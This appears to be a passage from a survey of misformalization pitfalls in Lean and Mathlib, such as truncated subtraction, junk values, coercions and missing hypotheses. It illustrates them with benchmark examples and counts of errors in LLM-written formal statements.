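Formalizing "the smallest n such that …" carries a similar risk. If a model writes it as an infimum and no such n exists, the infimum is 0, and 0 can be taken as the answer. Mathlib's `IsLeast` avoids this because it requires the number to belong to the set of such n.

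A default value can make the obvious formalization of a true integral formula false. The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2, where "to infinity" means integrating up to a bound and letting the bound grow. Mathlib's standard integral over the half-line requires the absolute value of the function to have a finite integral. The absolute value of sin(x)/x doesn't, so Mathlib gives the integral the default value 0.

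The strangest case comes from Voss (2025), in *Documenting lean pitfalls*, a forum discussion that Niels Voss started while compiling a guide to such traps, which the Lean community now hosts on its website. Joseph Myers warned about suprema and infima with a condition attached, and Floris van Doorn supplied a proof in Lean of the following:

```
(⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x) = 0
```

The sign `⨆` stands for a supremum, and Lean treats the line as two nested suprema. This is why the result is 0, although the line appears to describe the least upper bound of the numbers below −3, which is −3. The inner supremum runs over proofs that x < −3. If x is below −3, a proof exists and the inner supremum is x. Otherwise there are no proofs, so the inner supremum is that of an empty set, which has the default value 0. The outer supremum is then taken over all the numbers below −3 together with 0, and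 the largest of these is 0.

### Why Lean does this

A function in Lean must return a result for every input of its declared type. Division of real numbers takes two real numbers and returns one, so it must return something when the second is 0. Lean's designers could have declared division differently. In the discussion that Voss started, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had written a blog post on why 1/0 = 0, described three options for a related case, addition in `Fin n`. The user can supply a proof, at every use, that the operation makes sense; the operation can return an "optional" number that may be absent, which later formulas then have to unpack; or it can return a junk value. Buzzard called the first two options inconvenient.

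The convention that 1/0 = 0 does not lead to a contradiction in Mathlib. Multiplying both sides by 0 would give 1 = 0 only if 1/0 · 0 were 1, and Mathlib's theorem that a/b · b = a requires b to be nonzero. Textbooks attach this condition to the expression a/b, while Mathlib attaches it to theorems about division, and fewer of them need it than one might expect. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c also holds when c = 0, because both sides are 0.

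Defenders of the convention also say that the particular value is unimportant. Voss recalled the remark that 0/0 could return 37 and nobody would mind. He objected that theorems in Mathlib do rely on the specific values. Buzzard replied that he had known the remark wasn't fully accurate, but had kept it to stress that there only had to be some value.

I think the defence shows that the logic stays consistent and the library stays usable, but it only covers proofs. Someone proving a theorem about a/b soon finds out that b must not be 0, because the theorems they want to use require it as a hypothesis. Someone can miss this condition if they only write down the statement, since they don't have to apply those theorems.

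### Where a conversion goes

When a formula mixes number types, the elaborator inserts conversions called coercions, which Lean displays as `↑`. The position of a coercion can change the formula's value.

Let a = 3 and b = 5 be natural numbers, and suppose the statement needs their difference as an integer. If Lean subtracts first, it computes 3 − 5 in the natural numbers and gets 0, and converting 0 to an integer gives 0. If it converts first, it has the integers 3 and 5, and subtracting gives −2. With division, the late conversion loses the fraction:

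```
example : ((3 - 5 : ℕ) : ℤ) = 0 := by norm_num
example : (3 : ℤ) - 5 = -2 := by norm_num
example : ((7 / 2 : ℕ) : ℚ) = 3 := by norm_num
example : (7 : ℚ) / 2 = 3.5 := by norm_num
```

`ℚ` is the type of rational numbers, and `norm_num` is a tactic that evaluates numerical expressions. A conversion can't restore information lost in an earlier operation. If a statement introduces a natural number d with d = a − b, where a < b, and later uses d as an integer, d is still 0. Converting an integer to a natural number with `Int.toNat` also loses information, because it sends every negative integer to 0.

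In a plain arithmetic formula, Lean usually converts numbers to a common type before any arithmetic happens. The elaborator finds the most general number type among the variables and numerals in the whole formula, including both sides of an equation, and converts each of them to that type. So if a and b are natural numbers and z is an integer, `a - b = z` means ↑a − ↑b = z, and the subtraction is ordinary integer subtraction.

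That makes the rule sound safer than it is, because the elaborator treats some parts of a formula as closed units. The inside of a sum is one. Take a real number x and the equation

```
x = ∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, i / 2
```

where i runs through 0, 1 and 2. On paper the sum is 0 + 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. Lean works out the sum first, sees only natural numbers in it, and gets 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Only then does it convert the total to a real number. Writing `(i : ℝ) / 2` inside the sum fixes it.

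Even people who write Lean by hand can lose track of what its arithmetic symbols mean. Olšák (2020), in *integer subtraction / rational division*, was trying to prove an equation of the form a/b = 2^(c−d), where all four variables came from natural numbers, and found it hard to tell what the equation meant in Lean. He asked whether he could reserve special symbols for the truncated operations, so that the usual symbols would keep their usual meaning.

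Sometimes no single type will do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a formalization of "what is the smallest integer n such that 1/2 < n/9?", to which the answer is 5:

```
theorem omni_theorem_2926 : IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5
```

By default, Lean treats every number here as a natural number. Division then rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, which makes 9 the least member of the set. Declaring n as a real number would fix the division, but the set would then contain every real number above 4.5 and have no least member. n must be an integer and the fractions must be rational, as in `{n : ℤ | (1 / 2 : ℚ) < n / 9}`.

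### What type is a 2?

The numeral 2 can stand for a natural number, an integer, a real number or a member of many other types. According to Lean's documentation, a numeral counts as a natural number if nothing else constrains it. In an example on the same page, a function f takes integers, so both numerals in `f (3 - 5)` are integers and f receives −2.

Annotating one numeral is often enough to set the number type of a whole equation. Imperial College London's *An introduction to the real numbers*, a set of course notes for an earlier version of Lean, states 2 + 2 = 4 for real numbers as `(2 : ℝ) + 2 = 4`, where the annotation on the first numeral makes the others real too. Without it, the equation would be about natural numbers. 2 + 2 = 4 is true for both types, but `1 / 2 + 1 / 2 = 1` is true for the reals and false for the naturals, where `1 / 2` is 0.

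The best-known trap is in the exponent. A model that wants the square root of a real number x may write `x ^ (1 / 2)`. Since x is real, one would expect 1/2 to be real as well. But a real number can have a natural number, an integer or a real number as its exponent, and so the type of x does not settle the type of the exponent. The numerals fall back to natural numbers, 1/2 becomes 0, and x⁰ is 1:

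```
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ (1 / 2) = 1 := by norm_num
```

If √x is formalized as `x ^ (1 / 2)` and `1 / 2` is read as natural-number division, the exponent is 0 and the expression equals 1. The claim "if x < 25 then √x < 5" then reduces to 1 < 5, and "if √x = 3 then x = 9" is vacuously true because its hypothesis becomes 1 = 3. Either `x ^ (1 / 2 : ℝ)` or `Real.sqrt x` expresses the intended square root.

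Experts can miss this kind of error. In *Bugs in the book "Mathematics in Lean"*, Manthe (2023) reported that a proof in that textbook, a standard introduction to Mathlib, used integer division in the expression (1/2)^i, so the expression seemed to evaluate to 0. He proposed the same remedy, an explicit real type.

Reading the statement back doesn't always reveal a type error, because Lean normally displays numerals without their types. Sabbir Rahman gave an example in the discussion that Voss started. After some rewriting, Lean displayed both the goal and one of the hypotheses as y³ = 10, but the hypothesis didn't close the goal because the exponent 3 was a natural number in one and a real number in the other.

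### FormalMATH problem 5164

One benchmark problem brings most of this together. The source defines two sets, using "positive integer" for both a and b:

- M contains the numbers a² + 1.
- N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5.

The problem is to determine how M and N are related. The elements of N are the values of b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1 for b = 1, 2, 3, …, so N = {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}. Since M = {2, 5, 10, 17, …} contains every element of N except 1, M is a proper subset of N.

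Ammanamanchi and colleagues print the Lean version, in which `⊂` means "is contained in, but not equal to":

```
theorem quantitative_reasoning_zh_blue_41 :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

The formal statement includes the positivity condition for both a and b, but the subtraction causes an error. Lean evaluates the second formula from left to right, so it subtracts 4b from b² before adding 5. When b is less than 4, the difference should be negative, but Lean replaces it with 0.

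| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in the integers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in the natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

Lean's N is {5, 10, 17, …}. It no longer contains 1, which was the element that made N larger than M, and it no longer contains 2, which M has. Now N lies inside M, and the inclusion in the theorem is the wrong way round. A single number refutes the statement. M contains 2, and Lean can confirm that N does not:

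```
example (b : ℕ) : b ^ 2 - 4 * b + 5 ≠ 2 := by omega
```

The correct proof that a² + 1 belongs to N takes b = a + 2, because (a + 2)² − 4(a + 2) + 5 = a² + 1. When a is at least 2, b is at least 4, so nothing truncates and the proof works in the natural numbers. It fails only for a = 1, where b = 3 and the subtraction b² − 4b truncates. A prover would get stuck on that case. Wang and colleagues note that Lean's tactics for converting between types during a proof do not help here.

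Declaring x, a and b as integers would fix the theorem, and so would reordering the terms. In `b^2 + 5 - 4 * b` the addition comes first, and b² + 5 always exceeds 4b by (b − 2)² + 1, so the subtraction never truncates. The two orders are equivalent on paper, but with Lean's natural numbers only the rearranged one is right. Anyone who checks the translation by comparing it with the source symbol by symbol could miss the error, because the faulty version copies the source exactly.

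### Subtractions that do no harm

Not every subtraction of natural numbers is an error. Consider the exercise "if n is odd, then n² − 1 is divisible by 8":

```
theorem eight_dvd (n : ℕ) (hn : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1
```

Lean's subtraction agrees with ordinary subtraction for every n that the theorem covers. Truncation would occur only if n² were less than 1, which requires n to be 0, and 0 isn't odd. Moving the statement to the real numbers to avoid truncation would make it trivial, since every real number is divisible by 8.

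The formula n(n − 1)/2 for the number of pairs among n objects is safe, though less obviously, because it contains both a subtraction and a division. At n = 0 the subtraction truncates, but Lean then multiplies the result by 0. The product n(n − 1) is always even, so the division has no remainder to drop. The same formula written as n/2 · (n − 1) fails at n = 3, where it gives 1 · 2 = 2 instead of 3.

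A program that looks for risky subtractions has to tell these cases apart. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker tries to prove that b ≤ a for each subtraction a − b, and reports the subtraction if it can't. To avoid reporting the one in `eight_dvd`, it would have to prove that an odd number is at least 1 and that its square is too. Some of the 796 subtractions it reported across 13 benchmark releases may therefore be as harmless as this one.

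One can often avoid the question. In the discussion that Voss started, Terence Tao recommends replacing "for all n ≥ 1, P(n)" with "for all n, P(n + 1)". Each n − 1 in the first version becomes n in the second, which removes the subtraction.

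## Missing side conditions and lost generality

Some side conditions are stated in the text, as in "let n be a positive integer" or "suppose that V is finite-dimensional". Authors leave others to convention. A geometer who writes "triangle ABC" means that A, B and C do not lie on one line, and readers understand that x ≠ 1 in the fraction (x² − 1)/(x − 1).

A Lean statement must include its side conditions explicitly, such as that points are distinct or that a denominator is nonzero. If a model declares A, B and C only as points of the plane, they may coincide, and then "exactly one circle passes through A, B and C" is false. Similarly, the identity (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = x + 1 fails at x = 1, because Lean defines 0/0 as 0, while the right side is 2.

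A careful translator can catch a missing stated condition by checking each phrase of the text against the Lean version, but this doesn't work for conditions that the text leaves to convention. *Formal Conjectures* lists these two kinds of omission as separate types of error, and ranks unstated conventions as harder to repair for a Lean expert who doesn't know the field. Some conventions are so familiar that hardly anyone would think of them as conditions. For example, the same collection defines polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. A human reader adds "up to the degree" without noticing, but the first version required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. No polynomial satisfies this, because every coefficient above the degree is 0, as with the coefficient of x² in x + 1.

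### Which conditions a claim needs

An unnecessary condition can narrow a theorem, so the translator has to work out which conditions the claim depends on. One version of miniF2F contains this problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO): if √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, then −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8. On paper both roots must exist, so x lies between −1 and 3. Lean, however, gives the square root of a negative number the value 0. When x > 3, this makes the hypothesis false, so the condition x ≤ 3 can be omitted. When x < −1, the hypothesis is true but the conclusion is false, so the formal statement needs the condition x ≥ −1.

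- Without the condition x ≤ 3, nothing changes. For x above 3 the first root becomes 0, the difference is negative, and the hypothesis excludes x anyway.
- Without the condition x ≥ −1, the theorem is false. For x = −5 the difference is √8 − 0, about 2.83, so the hypothesis holds, but the conclusion says that x is at least −1.

The Lean version includes both conditions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues still fault it for not stating that the difference of the roots is positive, though they add that the omission may be immaterial. The omission is immaterial because a number greater than 1/2 is positive.

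### 997 points that may coincide

Problem 2 of the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad gives 997 points in a plane. If one joins every two of them by a segment and colours its midpoint red, show that there are at least 1991 red points. CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, first had this translation:

```
noncomputable def red_points {k} (points : Fin k → ℝ × ℝ) :
    Finset (ℝ × ℝ) :=
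  (Finset.univ (α := Fin k × Fin k)).image
    (fun x => midpoint ℝ (points x.1) (points x.2))

theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
    (red_points points).card ≥ 1991
```

The problem doesn't include the condition that the points are distinct, because "997 points" already implies it. In Lean, `points` is a list of 997 positions, which can all be the same. If they are, there is only one red point and the claim is false.

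The definition contains a second error, which makes the claim easier to prove. It takes midpoints over all pairs of indices, including pairs such as (5, 5), so each of the 997 original points is its own midpoint and becomes red as well. The standard proof starts with two points A and B at the greatest distance from each other. The midpoints between A and the other 996 points are all different and lie no further from A than half the distance AB. The same holds for B. The two groups share only the midpoint of AB, which gives 996 + 996 − 1 = 1991 red points. If points count as their own midpoints, A and B are red too, and the total is at least 1993. With distinct points, the bound in the first translation would therefore be two lower than the number of red points one can always find.

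The corrected version fixes both errors by removing the pairs (i, i) and adding the hypothesis `Function.Injective points`, which says that different indices give different points. In this example from the appendix by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the missing hypothesis made the statement stronger than intended, since a theorem claims more without its hypothesis. In general terms, however, they write that missing hypotheses leave a statement weaker than intended and easier to prove.

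### Finite dimension

ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate problems, omits a hypothesis from exercise 3.8 of Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. The exercise takes a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to W. It asks for a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the kernel of T (the vectors T sends to 0), and on which T takes all its values. The Lean statement allows V to have any dimension. Ammanamanchi and colleagues present this as their main example of a missing hypothesis and say the result needs V to be finite-dimensional.

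The exercise is to show that V has a subspace U that meets the kernel of T only in 0 and on which T takes all its values. This remains true without the assumption that V is finite-dimensional. Let U be a complement of the kernel. Every v in V is then a sum k + u with k in the kernel and u in U, so T(v) = T(k) + T(u) = T(u). Mathlib's lemma `Submodule.exists_isCompl`, which appears with its proof in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.LinearAlgebra.Basis.VectorSpace*, provides a complement for every subspace of every vector space, whatever the dimension. The proof relies on extending a set of independent vectors to a basis, which in infinite dimension uses the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms. Omitting the assumption therefore produces a more general theorem, from which the exercise follows at once.

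The same paper contains the opposite mistake. Its instructions for model judges include a sample statement that supposedly has all necessary hypotheses, a translation of Axler's exercise 6.16. In the exercise, U is a subspace of V, and the claim is that U = V if and only if only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of U. The Lean statement covers every real or complex inner product space, again without a condition on dimension, and this time the claim fails. Let V be the space of infinite sequences of real numbers whose squares have a finite sum, and let U contain the sequences with only finitely many nonzero terms. Only the zero sequence is orthogonal to all of U, but U ≠ V, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, … is in V and not in U.

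The instructions quote a wording of 6.16 that doesn't mention dimension. Textbooks often state such an assumption once for a whole chapter, so someone who receives a single exercise won't see it. The wording of 3.8 mentions finite dimension, but the result holds without it. Even specialists who were looking for missing hypotheses got both cases wrong, which gives some idea of how hard this is for a translator.

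### Conditions missing inside a hypothesis

If the condition is missing from one of the theorem's assumptions, that assumption becomes too strong and the theorem may be vacuous. This happened in FormalMATH problem 48, the divisor-sum problem `algebra_56552`, whose hypothesis omits the word "positive" that appears in the source.

An early CombiBench statement had the same fault with a condition that its source leaves to convention. The problem, from the 2011 IMO shortlist, concerns an infinite repeating word with minimal period N. The translator wrote that no number N′ smaller than N is a period:

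```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The source doesn't say that a period must be positive, and few mathematicians would think to add that condition. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean. This contradicts the hypothesis, which rules out 0 as a period, so any conclusion follows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that takes N′ = 0 and doesn't use the combinatorics.

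The same oversight in a definition changes what the defined term means. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, the number of elements expressible as a product of at most n generators is at most C·nᵈ. *Formal Conjectures* at first required this bound for n = 0 as well. The count is then 1, for the identity element, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. Setting d = 0 makes the bound the constant C for every n, so only finite groups would have had polynomial growth, excluding the standard example, the integers under addition. The maintainers replaced "for all n" with "for all n > 0".

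### "Determine when equality occurs"

Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO takes the side lengths a, b and c of a triangle. It asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

and then says "Determine when equality occurs." In several versions of miniF2F, the translator handled the side conditions well. The words "sides of a triangle" became the conditions that a, b and c are positive and that each is less than the sum of the other two. The inequalities between sides are essential, since a = 4, b = 6, c = 1 gives −24. Positivity is redundant, because adding c < a + b and b < a + c gives a > 0.

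But the Lean statement stops at the inequality, and the second task is gone. Another version of the benchmark calls the long expression d and has the conclusion

```
0 ≤ d ∧ (d = 0 ↔ (a = b ∧ b = c))
```

A translator who includes the equality case could still lose most of it by writing an implication instead of `↔`. The direction from a = b = c to equality is immediate, because every bracket in the expression is then 0. It is harder to show that equality occurs only for equilateral triangles.

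Tasks that begin with "determine" or "find" are easy to drop because their text doesn't include the answer, and without it the Lean statement has hypotheses but no conclusion to prove. *Conjecturing* (2025) gives the example "What are the real roots of x² − 4x?" The translator has to solve the problem first, take the answer from elsewhere or leave a placeholder.

A solver can fill a placeholder with an answer that only restates the question. *Formal Conjectures* puts the unknown answer in a separate definition, which the solver must fill in before proving the theorem. For the triangle problem, a solver could give "d = 0" as the condition for equality. The theorem would then be "d = 0 if and only if d = 0", and Lean would accept the proof. Lean can check that an answer leads to a valid proof, but a person still has to judge whether the answer is informative.

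### How a statement loses generality

The missing equality case is one way for a formal statement to cover less than its source. Another is to state a maximum as an upper bound. The maximum of x(1 − x) over the real numbers is 1/4, and these are two attempts to say so:

```
theorem bound_only (x : ℝ) : x * (1 - x) ≤ 1 / 4

theorem maximum :
    IsGreatest {y : ℝ | ∃ x : ℝ, y = x * (1 - x)} (1 / 4)
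```

The first statement gives only an upper bound, which would still hold with 1 or 100 in place of 1/4, so proving it doesn't show that the maximum is 1/4. `IsGreatest` also requires some x to reach the value, and here x = 1/2 does.

A translator may also replace a parameter in the source with a specific number. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix with entries 1 and −1 whose rows are orthogonal, and the Hadamard conjecture says that one exists in every size 4k. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the smallest open case is k = 167. A Lean statement for k = 167 alone would be a good research problem, but proving it would leave the full conjecture open.

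A formalization can also lose content by replacing a particular value with a general rule. Problem 6 of the 1981 IMO is to find f(4, 1981) for a function f defined by three rules. The miniF2F version is to prove that f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3 for all y, which doesn't give the requested number. Finding that number also requires the starting value f(4, 0) = 13 and 1,981 applications of the rule, which give a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3.

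The number type can also be too narrow. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* mentions goals stated for non-negative real numbers where the problem meant all real numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues add another case, statements about the real numbers that hold in any ordered field (a number system with the usual rules for arithmetic and order). For example, a² + b² ≥ 2ab holds in every ordered field, including those with infinitely small elements, which a theorem about the reals doesn't cover. Not every theorem about the reals generalizes this way. Every positive real number has a square root, but the rational numbers are an ordered field in which 2 has none.

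The case of `mathd_algebra_15` is less clear. The problem defines an operation on positive integers by a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. Two versions of miniF2F introduce a function `s` with this property and state `s 2 6 = 100`. The version from Harmonic, a company that develops provers, states only

```
theorem formal_2895 : 2 ^ 6 + 6 ^ 2 = 100
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify this as an incorrect translation and call it weaker. The general operation has disappeared, but very little mathematics is lost, because anyone who has a function `s` with the stated property can substitute 2 and 6 and use Harmonic's line to finish. However, the prover no longer has to apply the definition, which is half the work in such an easy problem.

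### When a broader or narrower statement still counts

Whether `formal_2895` and the Axler statement are faithful depends on how much freedom a translator should have, and researchers have given different answers.

A common standard for judging a formalization is equivalence. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) allows several translations of the same text at different levels of abstraction, provided that each is equivalent to the text by a chosen criterion. *The Faithfulness Gap* asks for provable equivalence to a formalization that competent mathematicians would accept. Provable equivalence ignores differences of notation, as it should, but it isn't enough on its own, because any two proved theorems imply each other. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that a proof of an implication may ignore the hypothesis and prove the conclusion directly. By this standard, Axler's exercise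 is equivalent to the version without finite dimension, but also to the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter relation, which allows a hypothesis or conclusion to be reworded but requires it to keep its role in the statement.

Another answer is to accept a formal statement that claims more than the original. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), a model judge compares a textbook statement with an English rendering of the Lean code. It first checks whether the rendering implies the textbook statement. If the converse also holds, the score is 3. If it doesn't, the formal statement is strictly stronger and scores 2, which the scoring rules describe as acceptable. This method suits the Axler exercise and correctly rejects the IMO inequality without its equality case.

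But this rule can accept false statements. If only the condition that the points are distinct is deleted from the corrected version of the 997-point problem, the result still implies the original, because a claim about all lists of 997 points includes the lists without repetition. The result would score 2 even though it is false, so a judge that accepts stronger statements also needs to check whether they are true.

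Other developers ask for a literal translation. The instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid a model to delete a hypothesis or replace a claim with a strictly weaker corollary to make a proof succeed. *AIProver* (2026) is stricter and requires the same hypotheses and the same conclusion. If a text says "e is idempotent (i.e., e² = e)" and Mathlib has a name for this property, the translator must use that name. Writing out e² = e counts as a different statement, even though the two are equivalent. This rule makes answers easier to compare, but it would reject the Axler statement, even though the exercise follows from it in one step.

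For someone who wants to use a theorem, the generous rule seems right as long as the stronger statement has a proof. But a benchmark should be as hard as the problems it is meant to contain. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* shows how much the choice of rule can change a score. One model translated the original test problems, and another, Goedel-V2-7B, tried to prove the resulting statements. The pair scored 77.5% with full credit for every proof, but 49.2% when proofs of excessively simplified statements received no credit. Under the full-credit rule, replacing the prover with the next best one lowered the score by only 7.8 percentage points.

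## Counts of error types in the output of language models

In textbook algebra, models seem to leave out hypotheses far more often than they get quantifiers wrong. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had six systems translate the 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's graduate textbook *Abstract Algebra*, then used a model to label the errors. Across all six systems, it labeled 1,639 missing hypotheses and 59 wrong quantifiers. Errors in number domains were not counted because the model had no label for them.

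### Fourteen labels for six systems

Five of the six systems had one attempt at each exercise: GPT-5, three general open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) and Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained for autoformalization. The sixth was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs on GPT-5 and is much newer than the model of the same name in the 2022 experiment. It could read Lean's error messages and try again until Lean accepted the file or Codex ran out of budget.

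The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, received each exercise with the Lean file and could attach as many of fourteen labels as applied. Seven of them matter most here:

| System | Files judged | Judged faithful | Missing hypothesis | Wrong quantifier | Wrong structure | Wrong object | Wrong conclusion | Conclusion too weak | Conclusion too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,808 | 45.1% | 174 | 5 | 331 | 253 | 235 | 189 | 7 |
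| Gemma 4 | 1,965 | 21.3% | 223 | 17 | 899 | 725 | 370 | 103 | 2 |
| Goedel | 1,962 | 24.3% | 304 | 15 | 649 | 564 | 505 | 207 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,727 | 25.8% | 242 | 6 | 536 | 696 | 390 | 102 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 926 | 2.7% | 391 | 11 | 409 | 378 | 500 | 45 | 0 |
| Codex | 1,989 | 51.2% | 305 | 5 | 215 | 120 | 176 | 338 | 4 |

Missing hypotheses outnumber wrong quantifiers by at least 13 to 1 for every system. The ranking of error types otherwise varies by system. The most frequent label is "wrong structure" for GPT-5, Gemma 4 and Goedel, "wrong object" for Qwen3.6, "wrong conclusion" for DeepSeek-R1 and "conclusion too weak" for Codex.

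The judge labeled 984 conclusions too weak and 29 too strong. Probably many more than 29 of the formal statements were stronger than the originals, because dropping a hypothesis usually strengthens a theorem, as in the 997-point problem, and the judge had a separate label for missing hypotheses.

The project also includes a quantifier error that certainly came from a model. In one exercise, R is a discrete valuation ring (roughly, a ring with a single prime) with maximal ideal M, and the task is to prove that for every n ≥ 0 the quotient Mⁿ/Mⁿ⁺¹ is a one-dimensional vector space over R/M. Mathlib has every concept the statement needs, yet none of the single-attempt systems wrote a version that Lean accepted. Codex did, but Lee and colleagues read its version and found that it had the wrong quantifier structure and lacked the defining property of a discrete valuation ring.

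### Errors that the software would have caught

Lee and colleagues had the judge read every file, whether Lean accepted it or not, so their table mixes misformalizations with statements that Lean rejects. For Gemma 4, most of these are rejected statements. Lean accepted at least one theorem or definition from Gemma 4 for only 233 of the 1,966 exercises (11.9%), compared with 867 for GPT-5 and 1,877 for Codex.

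The Codex row is therefore the closest thing in the table to a count of misformalizations, and its two largest entries are weak conclusions and missing hypotheses. Per 100 files, Codex has fewer wrong objects than GPT-5 without retries (6 against 14) but more missing hypotheses (15 against 10) and more weak conclusions (17 against 10). Perhaps an agent that can't state a condition in a form Lean accepts eventually drops the condition, and Lean then reports no error. The comparison can't establish this, because an agent differs from a single model call in more than its retries.

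Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*, counted only what the software rejects. They collected 56 definitions from Wikipedia's pages on machine learning and 30 from research papers, and had GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and DeepSeekMath-7B translate them for Isabelle. They then grouped Isabelle's error messages. GPT-4o's results on the 46 Wikipedia definitions that they kept for testing were:

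| Result, as a share of the 46 definitions | With GPT-4o's own imports | With corrected imports |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle accepts the code | 10.9% | 34.8% |
| Undefined item | 50.0% | 17.4% |
| Syntax error | 19.6% | 30.4% |
| Types that do not match | 13.0% | 23.9% |

Some definitions have more than one error and some failed for other reasons, so the columns don't add up to 100%. For the second column, Zhang and colleagues used the same translations and changed only the lines at the top of each file that name the libraries to load. This nearly doubled the share with mismatched types, presumably because Isabelle can't compare the types of terms whose libraries aren't loaded. The frequency of one error can therefore depend on how many files fail for another reason first.

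None of these rejected definitions is a misformalization. "Types that do not match" also does not mean a wrong number domain, since all the types match if a model consistently uses integers where the source has real numbers.

A count of Isabelle's error messages treats a mistranslation as a success if Isabelle accepts the code, as an example in the study's appendix shows. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive score and estimates the probability that competitor i beats competitor j as pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's translation omits the word "positive". It takes any two real numbers, so scores of 2 and −1 give 2, which can't be a probability. Isabelle first rejected the code because of a missing library, then accepted it once the import was corrected.

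### What a vote and a disproof leave behind

Benchmark developers usually discard doubtful statements before any person reads them, which affects which errors are left for experts to find. FormalMATH, the source of the divisor-sum theorem and problem 5164, is a good example because it reports how much each stage removed.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) drew on competition problems and undergraduate exercises for *FormalMATH*. GPT-4 translated a first batch, and they trained their own, smaller translation models on the 9,260 translations that Lean accepted. Those models produced several candidates for each problem, and the candidates went through four checks.

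First, Lean had to accept the candidate statement. General-purpose models, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then each translated it back into English, compared the result with the original problem and voted "aligned" or "misaligned". A single "misaligned" vote was enough to discard the statement. Next, a prover such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to prove the statement's negation. If it succeeded, the statement was false and was discarded. Finally, 12 people at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists read the remaining statements, which took 22 days and cost $6.89 per statement.

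| Check | Share left afterwards | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| Every model votes "aligned" | 31.7% | 60.7 |
| Nobody has proved the negation | 30.1% | 1.6 |
| An expert accepts it | 21.7% | 8.4 |

(The paper prints 32.7% for the share after the vote, but its other figures only fit together if the number is 31.7%.)

The experts rejected 28% of the statements they read. Those rejections make up only about an eighth of all the statements that Lean accepted and a later check removed, so sorting them by error type would describe only that eighth. The vote removed most of the others, including some that were surely correct, because one mistaken model could veto a good translation. The 60.7 points therefore aren't an error rate either.

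The vote depends on an English rendering, which tends to leave out number types. A model asked to translate `b^2 - 4 * b + 5` will most likely write b² − 4b + 5. In problem 5164, this matches the source exactly, even though the subtraction truncates in Lean. A swapped quantifier or a missing "positive" is more likely to show up in the English, where the voters can notice it.

The attempted disproof removes only false statements. According to the formal statement in Yu and colleagues' example, the numbers with a certain property are exactly 6, 9 and 15, and a prover refuted this by checking n = 7. The check may also catch a missing condition if the omission makes the theorem false. A weakened theorem is still true, and a theorem with impossible hypotheses is vacuously true, so neither can be disproved. Weakenings and vacuous theorems should therefore be relatively more common among the statements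 that reach the experts than in the models' raw output.

Both FormalMATH errors described earlier passed all four checks, since both statements are in the published benchmark. The divisor-sum theorem has a hypothesis that nothing satisfies, so the disproof attempt could not succeed. Problem 5164 is false, but the prover evidently didn't find a refutation, and the experts missed the truncation.

The vote also changed the mix of problems. The models agreed unanimously on about 30% of the statements from high-school competitions but only 4.63% of those from HardMath, a collection of advanced applied mathematics, so few translations of harder material reached the experts. Definitions with nested quantifiers, such as those of limits and continuity, belong mostly to university mathematics. A low number of quantifier errors among the experts' rejections would therefore partly reflect the shortage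 of harder problems.

### Experts, judges and their instructions

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, a different team from the one that tested Codex in 2022, began their error analysis with human readers. Two experts in Lean went through 100 statements written by models and described the most common errors:

1. The model misunderstood the problem.
2. It left out or wrongly added a mathematical concept or object, such as the constant in an indefinite integral.
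3. It left out or wrongly added a condition or conclusion, such as the equality case of an inequality.
4. It translated a mathematical object into the wrong Lean object.
5. It got the logical structure wrong, for example by writing only one direction of an "if and only if".
6. It mismatched types or left the type of a variable undeclared.

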